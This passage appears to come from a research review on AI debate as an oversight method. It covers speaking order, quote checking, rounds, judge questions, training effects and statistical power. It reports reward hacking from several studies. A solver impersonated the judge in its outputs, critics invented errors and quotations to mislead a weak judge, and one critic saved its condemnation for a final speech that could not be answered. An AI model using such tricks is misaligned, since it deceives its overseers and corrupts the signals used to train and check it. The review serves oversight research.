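The study's main result doesn't have this problem. The researchers made one side's speeches wordier, filled them with jargon, added logical fallacies, or built the later arguments around facts from that side's opening. They applied each technique to both sides of every story, so differences between the stories largely cancel out. Together, the techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them (p = 0.002).

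Speaking order may have mattered even here. People chose the first speaker in 71% of the unmanipulated debates, 67% of those in which the first speaker used one of the techniques, and 50% of those in which the second speaker did. The techniques seem to have helped only the second speaker, perhaps because the first was already winning most debates. But the first speaker always defended the same suspect, so its lead could come from the case it was given.

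The techniques may also have been more effective because of how the researchers built the debates. They rewrote the speeches of the side using a technique but left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The opponent was therefore still responding to the original version and could not point out the jargon or the fallacy. In a real debate, the opponent would be expected to expose tricks like these.

The second speaker in these debates had the extra reply and the last word. If people really do favour the first speaker, the advantage of being read first must be strong enough to outweigh both.

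### When debaters can change their own answers

Researchers also study speaking order in multi-agent debate, which is a different procedure. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and can then change their own, much as the experts could in Jiang and colleagues' disagreement resolution. There is often no judge, and the group's answer is the one most of the models end up with.

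Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and a majority vote then decided the group's answer. The researchers ran ten combinations of models on the same 798 multiple-choice questions, both with the stronger model first and with it last, so differences between the questions can't explain the effect of order, unlike in the detective-story experiment.

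| | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's answer prevails after an initial disagreement | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Group's answer is correct | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Speaking first gave the stronger model much more influence over the group's answers but raised the group's accuracy by only 2.3 points. The first row covers the 45% or so of questions where the two sides initially disagreed and the group adopted one of their answers, so a 21-point change in that row affects roughly one question in ten. The accuracy gain was smaller than that because the stronger model was sometimes wrong in these disagreements.

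The likely reason is that models give in to one another. Only the model that speaks first in the opening round answers without seeing another model's view. A stronger model that speaks last has read two weaker models' answers and may abandon a correct answer to agree with them. In a further test, Xu and colleagues instructed the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last. Its answer then prevailed 68.4% of the time instead of 58.8%, and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

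When a judge decides the debate and each debater has to defend an assigned answer until the end, a debater who hears the opponent first might write a better or worse speech, but can't switch sides. The first-speaker advantage in multi-agent debate is therefore weak evidence about what a judge would do, and it doesn't contradict the second-speaker advantage that Carro and colleagues found in 2025.

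An example from multi-agent research shows why the effects of reading order and speaking order need to be separated. Xu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues rearranged viewpoints that models had written independently. This changed only the order in which the models read the viewpoints, and the later ones had more influence on the final answer. Changing the speaking order also changed what each model knew when it wrote, and in that case the model that spoke first had the advantage.

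## Do the rules matter more once debaters are trained to win?

At least one rule, a limit on the length of critiques, matters more once debaters are trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to debate solutions to maths problems. When they did not limit the length of critiques, the critic learned to win almost every debate. Researchers have also trained debaters with different numbers of speeches, and an extra reply helped when the judge was weak. But in the four training studies that bear on these rules, nobody compared checked with unchecked quotes, simultaneous with sequential turns, or a silent judge with one who asks questions.

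### Why results from untrained debaters may not carry over

Most tests of the rules are inference-only, so they show how a model debates when it is prompted to win. It may debate differently after being rewarded thousands of times for winning. If removing a rule opens a loophole that the prompted model doesn't use, the judge's accuracy stays the same and the rule looks unimportant, even though a trained model might find the loophole and use it in every debate.

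Choosing the most persuasive of sixteen drafts, as Khan and colleagues did in 2024, imitates training only in part. Suppose a debater uses some trick in one speech out of 1,000. The chance that at least one of sixteen drafts contains it is:

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Without training, the trick would hardly affect the experiment, even if the judge fell for it every time, because few speeches would use it. In training, those few speeches win, so the model becomes slightly more likely to use the trick again, and this repeats until the trick is common.

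Each of the four rules could matter more for this reason. What follows is reasoning, not a set of findings.

An untrained debater may quote accurately even when nobody checks. If debaters are trained without a quote checker, an invented quote that wins the debate earns the same reward as a genuine one, so they could learn to invent quotes. With a checker, they could still learn to cut genuine quotes short in misleading ways.

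More rounds might start to help, because training could teach debaters to find flaws in an opponent's speech instead of repeating their own case. Training could also teach them to save a false claim for the last round, when the opponent can no longer answer it.

Under sequential turns, only the second debater can safely save a claim in this way. The second speaker's advantage could therefore grow with training.

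An untrained debater may answer the judge's questions directly even when the answers hurt its case, while a trained one could learn which evasions satisfy the judge. The questions also reveal what the judge is unsure about, which helps an honest debater clear up the doubt and a dishonest one exploit it.

### Which rules the training studies varied

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* trained debaters on QuALITY. The other two studies, both from 2026, used maths problems. One is by Kenton and colleagues and is separate from the 2024 study that Kenton also led. The other is by Wells and colleagues. Carro and colleagues cite it, along with other training papers, as evidence that debaters learn to exploit the judge.

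| Study | Speeches | Turns | Quote check | Rule varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan, 2023 | One each | Simultaneous | Yes | None |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024 | Two each | Simultaneous | Yes | One round or two |
| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | Solution and critique, with or without a further speech from each side | Sequential | None described | Number of speeches |
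| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Solution and critique, sometimes with a rebuttal | Sequential | None described | Number of speeches; length of critiques |

In all four studies, the judge was a model that read the transcript and asked no questions. The judges in the two maths studies could see the whole problem and solution, so they had no hidden text to learn about.

### Training on reading questions

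Radhakrishnan gave each debater a single speech because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. The debaters, based on Claude 2, had to anticipate objections instead of answering them. The judge gave each answer a score, and the debater defending answer A received this reward:

reward(A) = judge's score for A − judge's score for B

The debater defending B received the same amount with the opposite sign. Both debaters were copies of one model, so it learned from both the winning and the losing speech in every debate.

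In a further experiment, the judge was also trained on the correct answers to 1,586 questions. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the unaided baseline stayed at about 67%. Each figure averages over debaters of different strengths, so the rise mostly reflects what the judge learned. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

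*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found in 2024 that a judge became more accurate as debaters were trained to win, even though the judge itself was not trained. Each time a debater spoke, it wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the debate from both. The model then learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer. Its win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants also learned to persuade the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

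After training, the debater quoted 96% more words than before and the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the consultant's drop was barely significant. Quote checking may matter more after training, because a judge who trusts verified quotes gives debaters a reason to look for them. But Radhakrishnan's debaters didn't quote more after training, even though that study also checked quotes. Both studies always used the check, so they can't show whether debaters would have learned to invent quotes without it.

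The 2024 study also tests whether training makes extra rounds useful. It trained separate debaters for one-round and two-round debates, and the judge was equally accurate with both. If rebuttals had failed in earlier experiments only because the debaters weren't trained to use them, the judge should have been more accurate with the two-round debaters. However, the debaters went through only two cycles of training, so longer training could still give a different result.

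### When the critic can write as much as it likes

Kenton and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge provides the reward. They trained a single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play two roles. As the solver, it wrote a solution to a problem like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. As the critic, it read the solution and argued against it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If a share r of the votes favoured the solver:

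solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

For comparison, the researchers trained a solver on the judge's votes without a critic. It soon learned to raise its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. For example, it added comments impersonating the judge or an opponent to its solutions. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

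| What determined the reward | Solver's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The gain is only about 2 points, and it comes from comparing four training runs with a critic to three without. Accuracy also stayed near its peak when there was a critic. This result is more useful because in real use nobody would have the correct answers, so they wouldn't know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

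These results depend on a word limit for critiques. The solver's peak accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy also collapsed.

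Earlier tests of length showed little sign of this. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' 2023 pilot were about as accurate with long debates as with short ones, but those debaters were untrained, and both sides wrote more in the long debates. In the 2026 experiments, the critic could learn that writing more helped it win, and its opponent could not reply. The judges also differed, so training may not fully explain the difference in results.

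Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to turn order. The critic can adapt its argument to the solution, while the solver has to write a solution that will survive any criticism. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from the judge's preference for length. They also worry that a word limit might stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

### Instructions may matter less

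Training could also make some differences between studies less important. In inference-only experiments, the wording of the instructions can change the result a lot. Elasky and colleagues found that, with one pairing of debater and judge, debate improved the judge's score by 14.0 points under their main instructions and by 7.3 points under simpler ones.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two sets of instructions, telling the critic either to be honest and confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, because it got less reward for conceding.

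They then told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but it learned to ignore the instruction and reached a similar peak. But when the researchers weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing them.

### An extra reply, or the last word?

To weaken the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. They then compared a solution alone, with a critique, and with both a critique and a rebuttal. Each added speech kept the judge more reliable during training and made the solver more accurate. With the rebuttal, the solver almost matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

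By a reliable judge, they mean one with a high Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP count the correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. MCC is useful because accuracy alone can hide reward hacking. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything is right about 75% of the time, but its MCC is close to zero.

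The benefit of a rebuttal for a weak judge conflicts with Khan and colleagues' 2024 finding that extra rounds made GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate. Training the debaters may have made the extra speech more useful, but the judges were also weak in different ways. GPT-3.5-Turbo seemed to struggle with long transcripts, while Kenton and colleagues kept a more capable model from thinking at length.

Adding the rebuttal also gave the solver both another argument and the last word, which the critic had previously had. Either change could explain the improvement.

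Wells and colleagues' experiment suggests that it matters who speaks last. They trained one version with a solution and a critique, and another that added a rebuttal and a final speech from the critic. In the longer version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then condemn it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The solver still became more accurate during training, and with the weaker of two judges, both versions did better than training on the judge's verdict alone. They ran each version only once, so small differences between the results mean little.

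Kenton and colleagues think this experiment was too easy for the models at the start. They suggest that the researchers limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens because the debaters had nearly mastered the problems. That could explain why one study emphasises judge hacking and the other emphasises a reduction in it, but the studies also used different models, problems and word limits.

Training against the weakened judge also led the critic to routinely invent quotations from the solution, even though the judge was given the solution. A tool like the one used on QuALITY could have caught these, because the transcript contained the original text. The invented quotations fit the prediction about training without a quote checker, but only a training run with a checker would show how much difference it makes.

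### Can selection stand in for training?

Training debaters is expensive, so researchers would like to test rules without it. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to approximate training by selecting among many samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the resulting debates, and the team calculated what would happen if each side chose the speeches that served it best.

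On coding problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy, a form of reward hacking. Adding a critique reversed the loss. A rebuttal then raised accuracy further on coding problems and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. The effect of an extra speech therefore depended on the task, although the team used only 28 questions.

Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where training the critic looked essential because an untrained critic was no better than no critic. Selection may be too weak a substitute for training to settle this. Arcadia Alignment points out that selection works on one question at a time, whereas training could find a trick that fools the judge on every question.

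### What the critic has to know

A critic can improve training only if it improves the judge's verdicts. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied when this happens. They measured how accurately a judge would label a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect, since those labels could serve as rewards, but they didn't train any debaters. Their score gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

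| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. In the last two pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at classifying answers, and the judge checked far less of the work once a critic had spoken.

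Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added a mathematics task and instead described the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge.

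The two conditions may also respond differently to training. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when trained with the correct answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdict was too hard to change.

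## How can a study separate the effect of debate from the effect of its rules?

A study has to run both debate and consultancy under more than one set of rules and check whether debate's advantage over consultancy changes. Researchers can test some rules by editing finished transcripts, but others require new debates. Either way, detecting a 5-point change in debate's advantage takes about 9,400 independent judgements, far more than any published test of rounds, turn structure or judge questions has used.

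### Editing a transcript or running a new debate

A rule can change both how the judge reads a speech and what the debaters write. Editing a finished transcript isolates the effect on the judge, because the debaters have already written their speeches. Running a new debate under the rule measures both effects together.

| Rule | Edit to a finished transcript | What the edit isolates | What only a new debate can show |
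|---|---|---|---|
| Quote checking | Remove or change the tags | Whether the judge uses the tags | Whether debaters invent quotes when they know nobody checks |
| Rounds | Cut the debate after round *k* | Whether later speeches help the judge | Whether debaters write differently when they know the debate is short |
| Turn structure | Swap the presentation order (simultaneous debates only) | The judge's position bias | What a debater gains from seeing the opponent's speech and having the last word |
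| Judge's role | None | Nothing | How debaters respond to questions |

Even removing the tags from finished speeches doesn't cleanly isolate their effect, because the debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments saw the tags too. A speech may complain that the opponent's quote is unverified, which will confuse a judge who sees no tags.

A full test of quote checking would vary two things separately: whether the debaters expect a check, and whether the judge sees its result.

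Cutting a long debate short works well as a substitute for running a shorter one if the debaters don't know how long the debate will last. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues told debaters to leave out a concluding paragraph because more rounds would follow. With instructions like these, the first round of a long debate should be similar to a one-round debate. The two could differ a lot if debaters know the length or have learned in training to save a claim for the final speech.

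Testing the effect of turn structure or judge questions requires new speeches, but researchers can reuse the part of the debate that comes before the rule takes effect. Alice writes her opening under the same conditions in both turn formats, so a team could keep that opening and generate Bob's reply twice, once with her speech in view and once without. An unusually good opening then can't favour one format. All later speeches have to be generated anew for each format, or the debaters will be responding to speeches that aren't in their debate.

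The team also shouldn't select debates by their effect on the judges. Liu and colleagues kept a debate with an added rhetorical trick only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using the trick and moved none away. This selection method suits a search for weaknesses in human judgement, but it would exaggerate a rule's typical effect.

The effect of letting judges ask questions is the hardest to isolate. Deleting the questions from a finished transcript leaves answers without their questions, but keeping them can reveal the first judge's opinion to later judges. When Khan and colleagues trained a model judge on debates between people, they removed the human judge's last comment because it often revealed which answer that judge favoured.

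A study could compare three versions of a debate: nobody asks questions, one judge asks and another decides, or the same judge does both. Comparing the first two would show whether questions improve the speeches, and comparing the last two would show whether judges benefit from asking about their own doubts. When Khan and colleagues tested interactive debate with model judges, GPT-4-Turbo asked all the questions even when another model decided, so weaker judges never got to ask about what confused them.

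Running new debates also carries a risk, because a different rule usually needs different instructions. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant's instructions, concessions affected an extra 3% of questions. An expert who concedes gives the answer away, so the effect of a change in wording can be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

### A design that covers all four rules

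Suppose a team gives each rule two settings: quotes checked or unchecked, one round or three, simultaneous or sequential turns, and a judge who stays silent or asks questions between rounds. This makes 16 combinations. Running each with debate and consultancy would take 32 cells, but 14 of them are impossible or redundant:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations on paper | 16 | 16 |
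| Redundant, because a consultant has no opponent and so no turn structure | 0 | 8 |
| Impossible, because a one-round exchange has no gap for questions | 4 | 2 |
| Cells left to run | 12 | 6 |

A rule that lets the judge end the debate doesn't fit this design, because the number of rounds then depends on how the debate goes. A study has to test that rule separately, against debates of fixed length. The design also works only for tasks with a source text to check quotes against.

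The design has no one-round debates with judge questions, so the team can't compare one round with three to test whether those questions matter more in longer debates. It would have to compare two longer lengths, such as three rounds and six.

In a factorial design, each judgement helps to answer several questions. A team that runs only the three-round cells could average over turn structure and judge questions to measure the effect of quote checking, then use the same judgements to measure the effects of the other two rules. But if quote checking helps only when the judge asks no questions, the average won't show this. Detecting such a pattern takes about four times as much data as detecting an average effect of the same size.

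### The interaction contrast

The quantity that shows whether quote checking changes debate's advantage is an interaction contrast, a difference between two differences:

interaction = [accuracy(debate, checked) − accuracy(consultancy, checked)] − [accuracy(debate, unchecked) − accuracy(consultancy, unchecked)]

In the earlier invented example, debate's advantage was 12 points with checked quotes and 2 points without them, so the interaction is 10 points. The same formula works for rounds and judge questions, but not for turn structure, where the team can only compare the two kinds of debate directly.

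The size of the interaction between quote checking and format depends on whether the team measures accuracy in percentage points or in odds, the ratio of right verdicts to wrong ones. Suppose checking raises consultancy from 60% to 70% and debate from 85% to 90%. In percentage points, consultancy gains twice as much. In odds, both improve by a factor of about 1.6, so there is almost no interaction. Percentage points are easier to interpret, but odds give more weight to gains near 100%, which are harder to achieve. A team should therefore choose its scale before it sees the results.

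### How many judgements it takes

If judgements are independent and 75% accurate, each has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The interaction combines four accuracies, so with *n* judgements per cell:

standard error = √(4 × 0.1875 / *n*) = √(0.75 / *n*)

With 400 judgements per cell, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% interval of about 8.5 points either way. Even the 10-point interaction in the invented example would be barely distinguishable from zero.

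For an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of size *d* at the 5% significance level, the team needs:

*n* = 0.75 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting a 5-point change in debate's advantage over consultancy takes about 2,350 judgements per cell, or 9,400 across the four cells. Detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions takes a quarter of that total. A study can therefore be large enough to show that debate beats consultancy but much too small to show whether a rule changes that advantage.

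For comparison, Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements across their entire study. Model judgements cost less, but suitable questions are scarce. The two QuALITY question sets that the team used with model judges contain 691 questions in total.

### What pairing can and can't do

Pairing means using the same questions in every cell. Some questions are easy under any rules and others are hard, and pairing cancels out much of this variation. If verdicts on the same question in any two cells have a correlation of ρ:

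standard error = √(0.75 × (1 − ρ) / *n*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the team needs about 1,180 questions instead of 2,350 to detect a 5-point interaction. All 691 of Khan and colleagues' questions would still be too few, but they would be enough to detect an interaction of about 6.5 points.

The team could also run several new debates on each question. This averages out luck in the speeches, but it can't make up for having few questions. If *Q* is the number of questions and *m* is the number of debates per question in each cell:

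standard error = √[(τ² + *v* / *m*) / *Q*]

Here τ² is the variance of the true interaction across questions, and *v* is the random variance between debates on the same question. In an invented example with 400 questions, τ² = 0.09 and *v* = 0.285, the 95% interval is ±6.0 points with one debate per question and ±3.4 points with ten debates per question. Adding more debates on the same questions can't narrow it below ±2.9 points.

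Having more judges read the same transcript helps even less, because they all see the same good or bad speeches. When Khan and colleagues compared model judges on 400 questions, all the judges read identical transcripts. Agreement between those judges is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one judge, but it doesn't show that new debates would produce the same result.

A study should also average repeated verdicts rather than take a majority vote, because voting can change the effect being studied. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that majority voting raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 4 points in debate and slightly lowered it in consultancy.

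With human judges, pairing is harder because people remember what they have read. Khan and colleagues never gave a judge two questions about the same story, which left 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. A team can still use each question in every cell if a different person judges it each time. Each person should judge equally often in every cell, so that a few unusually trusting judges don't affect one cell more than another.

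Different studies can also use the same questions. Kenton and colleagues took their QuALITY questions from the 400 that Khan and colleagues used. If something unusual about those questions makes extra rounds useless, both studies would find no benefit.

### How much the published null results rule out

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) repeated the earlier tests of rounds and turn structure on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini judged debates between stronger models, with two or four rounds and simultaneous or sequential turns. Neither the number of rounds nor the turn structure had a significant effect, as in the 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues.

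The table applies the same arithmetic to these comparisons. It assumes one independent judgement per question in each condition and 75% accuracy.

| Comparison | Questions | 95% interval, either way | Difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: rounds | 400 | 6.0 points | 8.6 points |
| Kenton and colleagues: rounds and turn structure, reading tasks | 384 | 6.1 points | 8.8 points |
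| Kenton and colleagues: the same, closed tasks | 640 | 4.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Kenton and colleagues: the same, image task | 128 | 10.6 points | 15.2 points |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues: rounds and turn structure | 100 | 12.0 points | 17.2 points |

On these assumptions, if extra rounds improved accuracy by 5 points, an experiment with 400 questions would miss the improvement about 63% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with an effect large enough to matter.

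The real intervals are probably narrower than the table suggests. All three teams could compare conditions on the same questions, Kenton and colleagues asked most of theirs twice, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used several debaters and scored the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. But pairing results by question narrows an interval only if the analysis uses the pairing. For their main comparisons between protocols, Kenton and colleagues used a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the labels of two protocols within each question 10,000 times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. For rounds and turn structure, they plot a separate 95% interval for each condition. Requiring two such intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference directly. With 384 questions, the conditions would have to differ by 8.7 points before the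 intervals separated, although a difference of 6.1 would be statistically significant.

In the 2025 experiment, the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 84.6% after two simultaneous rounds and 85.6% after four. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these averages, so a reader can't tell how large a difference they rule out. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the lack of an effect as consistently replicated. Several null results make a large effect less likely, but they don't establish that the rules make no difference.

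Separate null results can wrongly suggest that no technique works. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiment, each of four rhetorical techniques moved verdicts by an estimated 7.1 to 11.1 points towards the side using it, but none of these effects was significant. Together, the four techniques had a clear effect of 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

The main human test of judge questions has a similar problem. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy in static and interactive debate, with roughly 240 judgements for each. At 88% accuracy, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 5.8 points either way if the judgements were independent. But the judgements came from only 21 people and 47 questions. If verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2 within each protocol and none between protocols, the interval grows to about 7.9 points either way. Letting judges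 ask questions could therefore have raised or lowered accuracy by several points.

### How to show that a rule makes little difference

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. The team first states a margin, such as 5 points. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points, the team can conclude that the two conditions are equivalent within that margin. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a harm of 5 points and the other to rule out a benefit of 5 points.

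The team should choose the margin before seeing the results and base it on the size of the effect under study. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate had a 22-point advantage with the model judge and a 10-point advantage with human judges. A change of 5 points would be less than a quarter of the advantage with the model judge but half of the advantage with human judges, so a human study needs a tighter margin.

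Under the table's assumptions, 400 questions give a 90% interval of slightly more than 5 points either way, so the team couldn't declare two conditions equivalent within 5 points even if their measured accuracy were identical. If the true accuracies are equal, the team needs about 1,280 judgements per condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 3,570 for equivalence within 3 points. Showing that an interaction is smaller than 5 points takes about 2,570 judgements per cell.

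Some existing data could be enough to show that a rule has little effect on accuracy, if researchers pair the verdicts by question. Suppose that changing a rule changes the verdict on only 20% of 400 questions. If the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel out, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy is about 3.7 points either way, which is narrow enough to establish equivalence within 5 points. Researchers who still have their verdicts for each question could run this test without any new debates.

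### What shared code and benchmarks settle

Shared code could make the rules easier to compare, but the published tools cover only some of them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues released SOlib, a Python library for comparing oversight protocols. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) presents a library from the company Haize Labs for building model judges from smaller parts, and uses debate as an example. Khan and colleagues released the code for their experiments.

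| | Quote checking | Rounds | Turn structure | Judge questions in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOlib | None described | A setting | A setting | None described |
| Verdict's debate example | None described | Fixed by the user | Sequential | None |
| Khan and colleagues' experiments | Yes | Usually three, up to six | Simultaneous | With and without |

SOlib is the most useful of these for testing rounds and turn structure, because changing either one takes a single setting. A researcher could add quote checking or judge questions to SOlib or Verdict, but two teams that did so separately might choose different rules for matching quotes or let the judge speak at different times. Even with the same library, their results wouldn't be comparable unless they also shared these choices.

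SOlib also comes with a measure that doesn't depend on how often a consultant is right. The agent score difference compares an expert's reward for arguing for the correct answer with its reward for arguing for the wrong one. In the version used for the main results:

agent score difference = 2 × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the judge assigns to the expert's answer when the expert defends the correct one, and *p*₀ is the same probability when the expert defends the wrong one. A score of 2 means the judge always believes correct answers and never believes wrong ones. In simultaneous debate between identical models, the score is equivalent to how much the judge believes the correct answer. In consultancy, it measures whether the expert does better by being honest, without assuming that half of all consultants lie.

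The benchmark also includes a protocol called propaganda, in which one expert makes a single argument and the judge can't ask questions. Comparing it with consultancy should help isolate the effect of interaction. In 2025, propaganda scored 1.23 and the four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking to the expert makes the judge easier to manipulate.

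However, the instructions also differed. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their answers or arguments were correct, and that their only goal was to convince the judge. Propaganda experts were told to argue as well as they could and to look for a plausible interpretation that would make their answer right. The lower scores could come from the questions, the longer exchange or the more aggressive instructions. Shared code lets anyone read the prompts and see this confound, but it doesn't remove it. A better benchmark would let researchers switch judge questions on and off while keeping the rest of the instructions the same.

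### What to report

A reader needs these details to tell an effect of debate from an effect of its rules:

- For quote checking, report how the software matches quotes and whether the judge, the debaters and any model that selects drafts see the result. Give the share of quotes that fail the check, separately for correct and incorrect answers.
- For rounds, report how many there were, whether the debaters knew this, and the length limits per speech and for the whole debate. Say whether shorter debates were new or cut from longer ones.
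- For turn structure, report what each debater had seen before writing, the presentation order, and how the team assigned answers to speaking positions. Give the second debater's win rate as well as the judge's accuracy.
- For the judge's role, report who asked questions, who decided, and whether the judge could end the debate. Say whether the same rules applied in consultancy.
- For every comparison between rules, report the number of questions, debates and judges separately, and give an interval for the difference. If the claim is that a rule doesn't matter, state the margin.
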